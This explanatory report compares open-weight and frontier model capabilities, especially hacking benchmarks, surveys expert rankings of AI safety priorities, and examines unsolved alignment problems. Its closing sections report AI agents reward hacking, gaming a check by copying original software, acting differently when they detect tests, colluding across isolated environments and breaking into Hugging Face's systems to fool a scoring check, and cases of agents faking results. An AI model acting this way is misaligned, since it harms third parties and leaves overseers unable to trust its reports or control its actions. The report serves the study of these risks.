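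People disagree about how much the leading Chinese models rely on distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The allegation remains unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. The Decoder notes that American advocates of open-weight models increasingly regard distillation as a legitimate technique.

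The evidence about Kimi K3 is also indirect. The model came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks but was much weaker at hacking and mathematics, which The Decoder says could be a sign of distillation. A model trained on another model's outputs might do well only on the subjects those outputs cover. But Moonshot AI might instead have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking and mathematics, which would produce the same pattern of results. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Anthropic's Claude models was clearly part of the explanation for Kimi K3's performance but nowhere near all of it, and notes that the model is also very large.

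If distillation matters a great deal, followers depend on the leaders in a way that the cost model does not capture. They could catch up quickly with any model they can query, but would struggle more to match one that its developer offers only to selected customers. They would also find it harder to overtake the leaders, because they would have no stronger model to learn from.

### Theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a finished model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues expect that competitors, states and major terrorist groups may try to steal weights from the leading developers. They discuss such theft as a threat, and how often it succeeds is hard to know because thieves have good reasons to keep quiet and victims may not notice or may not want to say.

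The measurements of the diffusion lag compare models that people can test, so they would miss a secret theft. Theft could make the real lag far shorter for one capable attacker, who might even get a model that the developer is still testing. The stolen model may not reach many others unless the thief sells it or publishes the weights. If the weights are published, the model can spread like any other open-weight model.

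### How far behind are open-weight models?

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score of general ability. To calculate the lag for each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better.

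"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they instead required its best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

The difference in scores also suggests a lag longer than four months. It averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

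Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their most capable models, so the comparison can leave those models out.

Dangerous capabilities may spread at a different speed from general ability. Of these, hacking has been studied in the most detail. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, compares two open-weight models with earlier closed models. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each might have been the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

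The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Tasks | Typical experience |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | A technical background but little knowledge of cybersecurity |
| Apprentice | 25 | 1–3 years in cybersecurity |
| Practitioner | 19 | 3–10 years |
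| Expert | 8 | More than 10 years |

Each model had five attempts per task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack alone on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when it came out.

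AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. AISI trusts its results on long attacks less than those on short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. The results also don't show whether a model that gets stuck lacks a particular hacking skill or can't keep track of a long plan.

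The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so its own costs may have been different.

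AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. It also warns against assuming the lag will stay the same. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out in February 2026 or earlier, and in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

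### Kimi K3 and later models

Kimi K3 came out in July, three months after those jumps. UK AISI and its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested it against the strongest American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Their assessment reports scores but doesn't estimate a lag in months.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
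| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which the model gained full control | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* is the source of the 76% figure and also reports that GLM-5.2 never gained full control. Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 but had not caught up with the April jumps. The two institutes describe their results as preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

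GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released later, came closer. Barry compared it with closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), said at the end of September that models with abilities similar to Claude Mythos Preview's had arrived, five months after Anthropic announced that model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its estimate is close to Barry's six to seven months.

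Other groups have used different tests. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and rated each model by how long a human would need to do the tasks it could complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a visual reasoning test based on 60 photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture.

| Measurement | Subject | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
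| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. The lag fell in AISI's tests but rose slightly on Epoch AI's general index, and Barry's newer estimate is near the top of AISI's range. The studies use different tasks and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another, so a difference of a month or two between them means little. In all of them, the lag has been months rather than years.

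### Months and distance

Open-weight models can trail closed models by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index on which GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60. When the frontier moves quickly, each month of lag represents more progress. This is why thezvi, who guessed in July that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, added that the months had become "denser".

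Lyptus Research found that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also found that open-weight models were 5.7 months behind, which suggests they could handle tasks roughly half as long.

The number of months by which open-weight models trail the best closed models determines how much time there is to prepare. The gap in ability between them affects whether defenders using the best closed models can outmatch attackers using open-weight ones. If progress speeds up, the time to prepare can shrink while the defenders' advantage grows.

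### What the measured lags leave out

Benchmark results are weak evidence of how reliably a model can carry out an attack. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models managed it six and seven times. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, since at 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is 65%. But the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, an early failure might lead defenders to block later attempts.

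*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model violated instructions to get correct answers in one evaluation by the company Irregular, but succeeded at multi-stage attacks in another. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that many of the AI-generated attacks researchers had seen weren't very good, and that few criminals yet had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

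The weights are also of limited use to someone who can't run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Indian Express article *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 2,800 gigabytes, or the memory of almost 90 high-end consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. It uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks at a time, which reduces computation, but the others must still be ready for use. A person can rent access from a hosting company instead, but the company might notice what they are doing. So a private individual may have to wait longer than a well-funded group, until smaller models reach the same level. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

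What a model can do also depends on how much computing power its user can afford. When Lyptus Research let OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex process ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of the tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At the rate of progress since 2024, that improvement would otherwise have taken about ten months. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, a rich attacker could make up for a six-month lag by spending more. An attacker with little money might not even get the performance shown in benchmarks.

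Results for one skill don't reliably carry over to others. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 did as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, but CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability significantly below the strongest closed American models. AISI says its estimate of the lag applies only to hacking. Epoch AI's general index is broader, but because it averages many benchmarks, it could hide a single dangerous skill that spreads much faster or slower than the rest.

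There is a serious gap in the evidence on biological weapons. We can't infer from a lag of a few months in coding or hacking how soon an open-weight model could guide a novice through laboratory work. Pilz and colleagues also worry about small, specialised biological systems, which a modest laboratory could train and publish itself, and comparisons of large language models don't cover these.

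## Which safety problems do researchers rank as most pressing?

A diffusion lag of a few months leaves too little time to solve every safety problem, so researchers have to choose where to start. Experts scored priorities in three studies published since 2025. Two of the studies compared work that someone could fund, and the third compared harms that might happen by 2030. Two international documents also describe the main problems, but without scoring them.

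### What to work on first

The broadest ranking of research comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who described their jobs worked at universities, and only one worked for a government.

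Each respondent picked the fields they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

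O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score they call promise:

promise = mean importance × mean tractability.

Each area's score is its importance rating multiplied by its tractability rating, up to a maximum of 25. An area needs to do well on both to rank highly: one rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability scores 10, while one rated 4 on both scores 16. The ranking covers 76 areas, after excluding 29 that had fewer than three ratings on either question. The table shows the top six, the bottom three and one from the middle.

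| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
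| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 74 | Why very large networks can generalise well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | How training algorithms search for low error | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

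AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision. Scheming means secretly working towards goals that the developer didn't intend. Situational awareness includes an AI system's ability to detect when it is being tested.

Most of the top-ranked areas involve practical work on early warning, and the bottom three are all theory about how neural networks learn. But the top area's rank is based on just three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one rater had answered 4, the area would have come third, and a single 3 would have put it sixth. The results for hidden abilities and for oversight of agents are much firmer, because more people rated these areas and their answers were among the most consistent in the survey.

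Different people rated different areas, so a gap between two scores may partly reflect who answered. Specialists might also favour their own subject, which O'Brien and colleagues could not check because the survey was anonymous. This bias can't have been strong in every area, though, since the people who gave theory such low scores had chosen it as a field they knew.

One respondent worried instead that research in the top-ranked area, predicting what abilities will appear in larger models, could also help developers build those abilities and so cancel out the benefit to safety. The respondent suggested funding independent and academic researchers to do the work.

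The ranking depends heavily on the $10 million in the definition of tractability. Access control and interface hardening, which limits how people and programs can reach a model, ties for third in importance but ranks 44th for promise because of its low tractability. Keeping a model from copying its own weights to another computer scores 4.00 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and ranks 58th for promise. Most of the areas with the widest gaps between importance and tractability are in security, where progress may take larger budgets and more than two years. The ranking is therefore more useful for deciding where to give a modest grant than for identifying the most dangerous unsolved problem.

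Importance and cost also pull apart in security. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, compared 68 possible projects for protecting AI systems and defending against AI-assisted attacks. Most of them work at RAND, a research institute, or at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then estimated the effort, and the researchers counted existing attempts to do the same thing. They combined the three figures as

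cost-effectiveness = mean importance ÷ (mean effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The 1 stands for the new project. If three groups are already working on a problem, a fourth gets credit for only a quarter of the problem's importance.

Before averaging, they converted the ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. This gives a lot of influence to people who consider a project vital. Suppose ten people all rate one project 4, while three of them rate another project 5 and the other seven rate it 3. The first project has the higher plain average, 4 against 3.6, but after conversion it scores 10 and the second scores 30.7.

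A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, with 46.9 points. It was followed by sharing threat intelligence with AI companies (46.8), rules for what AI agents are permitted to do (46.0), confidential computing, which uses secure hardware to protect weights and data while a model is running (42.7), and using AI to write more secure code (41.0). The exact order means little because, with at most 14 raters, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would add at least six points to a project's average, which is more than the gap between first and fifth.

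The ranking by cost-effectiveness is very different. An open collection of security guidance and tools ranks first at 2.29, although it scores only 8.75 for importance. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems score 1.74, and standards for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) score 1.27. Confidential computing scores 0.02. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that many of the most important projects need government action or deep technical research, whereas the cheap projects supply basic tools that the field still lacks.

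Irregular sells auditing and red-teaming, and its staff helped design the workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had reviewers with no financial stake check whether it influenced the recommendations. Auditing is missing from the paper's published list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, even though it has the second-highest score.

The IAPS results support at least one of these judgments. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated confidential computing 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, so both groups consider it very important and fairly hard. It ranks 23rd in one study and fourth in the other largely because only the first ranking accounts for difficulty.

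### What might go wrong by 2030

A research area can be promising even if the harm it addresses is unlikely, so ranking risks requires separate evidence. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected this evidence with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

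The experts considered 24 risks over five years, and each estimated the severity of only those they had expertise in. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning that companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

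| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 71 |

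Some of these categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

The top five risks have almost equal mean severities, and these averages give considerable weight to moderate harm. The chance of catastrophe matters more for an argument about global damage. Misaligned AI is not among the top five by mean severity, but the experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. That is higher than their estimate for false information, but the estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for false information alone runs from 9% to 18%.

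A "catastrophe" in this study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of the kind of event that the vulnerable world hypothesis describes. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with much stricter thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

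The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures like this, because they didn't ask the experts for a joint estimate and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

Even the separate estimates may be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry most about the subjects they study, and some had nominated themselves. Earlier research found that such specialists often consider extreme outcomes much more likely than "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. The order of the risks may be more reliable than the percentages. When all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the full list, 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, and 24%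 chose concentration of power, which came second. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 22%. No risk was chosen by even a third of the panel, so this was far from a consensus.

Comments on misaligned AI were especially divided. One expert wrote that researchers have no unified theory of how goals emerge in AI systems. Others denied that AI has goals of its own, and one argued that any harm would come from human values built into the model.

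The panel agreed more about who should act. It held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) most responsible, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks. It considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable but much less responsible. Among economic sectors, it considered information, finance and national security the most exposed. This supports the account of externalities in premise 3, because the organisations best placed to prevent the harm would not suffer most of it. However, the panel mostly assigned responsibility to organisations its members didn't work for. Of the experts who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine at a frontier AI company.

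### Agreement without votes

The Singapore Consensus came out of a 2025 meeting of AI researchers, companies and officials. Its first edition grouped safety research under three headings: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July after a second meeting in May, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who commented on several drafts but didn't score anything. The new edition adds a fourth heading, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

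It names three priorities as critical after the previous year's events:

- preventing misuse and preparing society for it
- making open-weight models safer
- developing tests, alignment methods and controls that still work on AI systems that resist oversight.

Resistance to oversight includes some models' ability to detect when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so people may struggle to check whether that supervision works.

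Twenty-nine governments back the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Saeri and colleagues cite the series as a catalogue of threats ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control. The report is less useful for choosing between those threats. The Singapore Consensus draws on it for research proposals, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and sits on the Consensus's steering committee. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that separate groups reached the same view.

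The Singapore group still showed that people from rival companies in rival countries could accept the same agenda. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, though they took part as individuals. But it is easier to agree on a list when every group can add its subject and nobody has to rank them. A summary for policymakers covers seven areas, from biological weapons to mental health, without ranking them. The contributor list also includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which released several of the most capable open-weight models of 2026.

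### Comparing the lists

| Source | Who took part | What they compared | Method | Leading results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 researchers, December 2024 to March 2025 | 105 research areas | Importance × tractability | Forecasting new abilities; tests for weapons, deception and hacking; oversight of agents |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, September to November 2025 | 24 risks to 2030 | Three rounds of severity estimates | Dangerous capabilities; competition; weapons and cyberattacks; concentration of power; false information |
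| Gekker and colleagues, importance | 14 workshop participants | 68 security projects | Average of converted ratings | Deterring theft and sabotage; sharing intelligence; permissions for agents |
| Gekker and colleagues, cost-effectiveness | The same 14, plus 7 experts on effort | The same projects | Importance ÷ effort, reduced for existing work | Shared guidance; auditing; red-teaming standards |
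| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 contributors, 2026 | Technical safety research | Discussion and written comments | Misuse; open-weight models; AI that resists oversight (in no order) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | More than 100 experts | Evidence on AI risks | Review | No ranking |

Researchers agree most clearly that AI agents are a priority. Oversight of agents ranked fourth in the IAPS survey, and permissions for agents ranked third for importance in the security study. That study also lists a plan for managing the risks of agents among its most cost-effective projects. The Singapore Consensus has a companion report on agents. The agreement is more convincing because these groups had different expertise and asked different questions.

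Support for testing dangerous capabilities is nearly as wide. The Singapore Consensus asks for harder tests of hacking ability and for studies of how much AI would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Gekker and colleagues' work on auditing and red-teaming serves a similar purpose for security. The Delphi panel considered dangerous capabilities one of the most severe risks, though it didn't rate tests for them.

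Early warning has narrower support. Forecasting new abilities ranks first only in the IAPS survey, based on those three importance ratings. The closest project in the security study would examine how particular hacking abilities could affect society. It makes the list of cost-effective priorities but scores only 13.2 for importance.

Some people took part in more than one of these exercises. At least ten contributors to the Singapore Consensus, including Stephen Casper, one of its three lead writers, were also authors or named participants in the Delphi study. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means the six lists are not independent evidence.

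Many of the differences come from which options each group could choose. Competition and concentration of power are near the top of the Delphi list but missing from the IAPS ranking, because O'Brien and colleagues included only technical research. The Singapore Consensus also excludes policy research. Nobody in either project voted that competition was unimportant. Deterring theft by other states could come first in the security study because its organisers accepted proposals for government policy.

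The time horizon also affects how loss of control ranks. Experts who expect misaligned AI to become most dangerous after 2030 could give it a modest score for the next five years and still consider it the greatest danger. False information is already widespread, so it scores highly on average severity even with a lower chance of catastrophe. In the IAPS survey, loss-of-control problems were scattered across the ranking. Tests for deception came third, methods for controlling an untrusted model came 15th, and stopping a model from copying itself came 58th. The harm is much the same in each case, so the spread mostly reflects how much the raters thought $10 million could achieve.

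The surveys are also getting old, since both the IAPS respondents and the Delphi panel answered before the April 2026 jumps in hacking ability. The Singapore Consensus, which came afterwards, reports that the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software had risen by over 1,000%. It also says that scientists broadly expected hacking ability at the level of Claude Mythos Preview to spread and cause disruption within months.

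Some of the highest-ranked work may also have become harder since early 2025, when respondents thought modest grants would bring real progress on testing. The Singapore Consensus says that behaviour which undermines oversight has since become a major obstacle to safety tests in practice. This strengthens the case for work on finding hidden abilities, which includes detecting when models deliberately underperform in tests. It also casts doubt on the high tractability scores for tests that take a model's behaviour at face value.

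### Problems that grow with the number of developers

None of these groups asked whether a problem would get worse as more developers gained the same capabilities. The risk models described earlier suggest that the answer depends on how each harm occurs.

Competition is the most direct case, since more rivals usually means more pressure to cut corners. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the Delphi study, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". The panel expected mitigations to lower the chance of competition causing a catastrophe from 16.6% to 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. Saeri and colleagues say they can't tell whether the experts thought this risk was easier to reduce or it simply had further to fall.

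The danger from weapons and cyberattacks depends mainly on how many people have access to a capable model, while the danger from misaligned AI depends mainly on how many developers there are. A shared solution to misalignment would help all the developers, but only if they used it. Similarly, one team can publish a good test, but each developer still has to run it on each new model and act on the result.

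Problems between agents could grow faster than the number of developers. If five developers each release one kind of agent, 10 pairs of different agents might interact in unexpected ways. With 50 developers, there are 1,225 pairs. Most pairs may never interact, or may do so harmlessly, but nobody could test them all. In the IAPS survey, every area of research on interactions between agents ranked in the top 30.

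Concentration of power may ease as the number of developers grows, because no single company would control the most capable systems. It might still persist, because the largest companies could own most of the computing power and the Delphi category also includes unequal benefits. Unemployment depends more on how widely businesses use AI than on how many companies build it. Environmental harm depends mainly on the total amount of computing, which would increase if many developers trained similar models.

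Protecting weights from theft is a special case because it becomes less valuable once an equally capable model is free to download. Several of the projects that Gekker and colleagues' participants rated most important, including deterrence, confidential computing and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights, mainly keep a lead from being stolen. They lengthen the diffusion lag *D* in the earlier formula but do little to shorten the safety delay *S*, so their benefit depends on what researchers achieve in the extra time.

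Open-weight safety, by contrast, becomes more important as capabilities spread, but the scored rankings barely cover it. None of the 76 areas in the IAPS ranking or the 18 priorities in the security agenda is specifically about open-weight models. The closest IAPS area is probably limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks, which ranked 62nd, with scores of 3.6 for importance and 2.8 for tractability. Only five people rated it, and they disagreed strongly about whether $10 million would make a difference. The Singapore Consensus does make open-weight safety a priority, partly because users can remove a released model's safeguards relatively easily.

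## Which alignment problems remain unsolved, and do they spread with the models?

A developer who adapts a released model inherits any faults from its training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that AI agents in their own tests had acted against real people or organisations without permission. These reports bear on three open problems: training rewards that miss what the developer wanted, behaviour that changes outside tests, and the lack of any measurement that can show a system is aligned. Few later developers will have as much money or expertise to spend on alignment as these three organisations.

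### Rewards that miss what was intended

In the reinforcement learning stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program checks whether the model's software passes a set of tests, the model can score well by writing good software or by finding and copying the expected answers. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game from about ten years earlier, in which an agent kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course.

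Suppose honest attempts at a hard task succeed 2% of the time, attempts to cheat succeed 20% of the time, and a success earns the same reward either way. If the model tries each equally often, cheating earns ten times as much reward, so training reinforces it more. If the task is impossible, only cheating earns any reward. The developer can penalise cheating when it detects it, but training then favours methods of cheating that go undetected.

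OpenAI found signs of this process when it re-examined a training run behind one of its internal research models. During the run, agents became more likely to look for hidden files, inspect system settings and probe the limits of their tools, and training reinforced the behaviour. In another case, an agent asked to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, submitted a copy and earned a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent briefly questioned whether this was allowed. OpenAI thinks such training may have contributed to the model's later break-ins, but has not reported an experiment that isolates the cause.

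### Behaviour that changes outside tests

Developers can reward and check behaviour only in situations they create. A model might learn to respect limits everywhere or only in situations that resemble its training, and either way it would earn the same reward until it faced an unfamiliar situation. A model that can recognise a test could also behave well just to pass it.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to train OpenAI's o3 model out of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests unlike the training. But the trained model also more often mentioned that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when nothing indicates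 a test.

Agents can learn a good deal about who is testing them. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. Despite their precautions, the agent named the organisation, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed some of AISI's recent research activities. The experiment did not test whether the agent would behave any worse without these clues.

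A model can also behave differently in different settings without trying to look good. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and control software that ChatGPT uses. A test of the bare model would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the danger to ChatGPT's users, and vice versa.

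### The measurement problem

Even perfect test results leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model fails each test independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of about

*p* = 3/*n*.

A model that passes 1,000 tests could therefore still fail 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times a day if it did a million tasks a day. Showing that it fails less than once in a million tasks would take about three million tests without a failure. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use, that the model behaves the same way in both, and that the testers notice every failure. The two problems above cast doubt on all three assumptions.

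OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how hard it is to judge a model's alignment overall. OpenAI describes it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model is also harder to supervise through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, AISI found that in simulations Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised attacks on software that other organisations depend on. These findings may all be correct, since each concerns a different situation, but there is no agreed way to combine them.

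The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That is too many to be a single isolated accident, but the failure rate is still unknown because nobody knows how many tasks the agents did or how many failures went unnoticed.

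### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR and the other for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

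The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended for release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

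Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out their flags by other means. They then assumed that OpenAI's scoring program would check how they had found the flags, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. The program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

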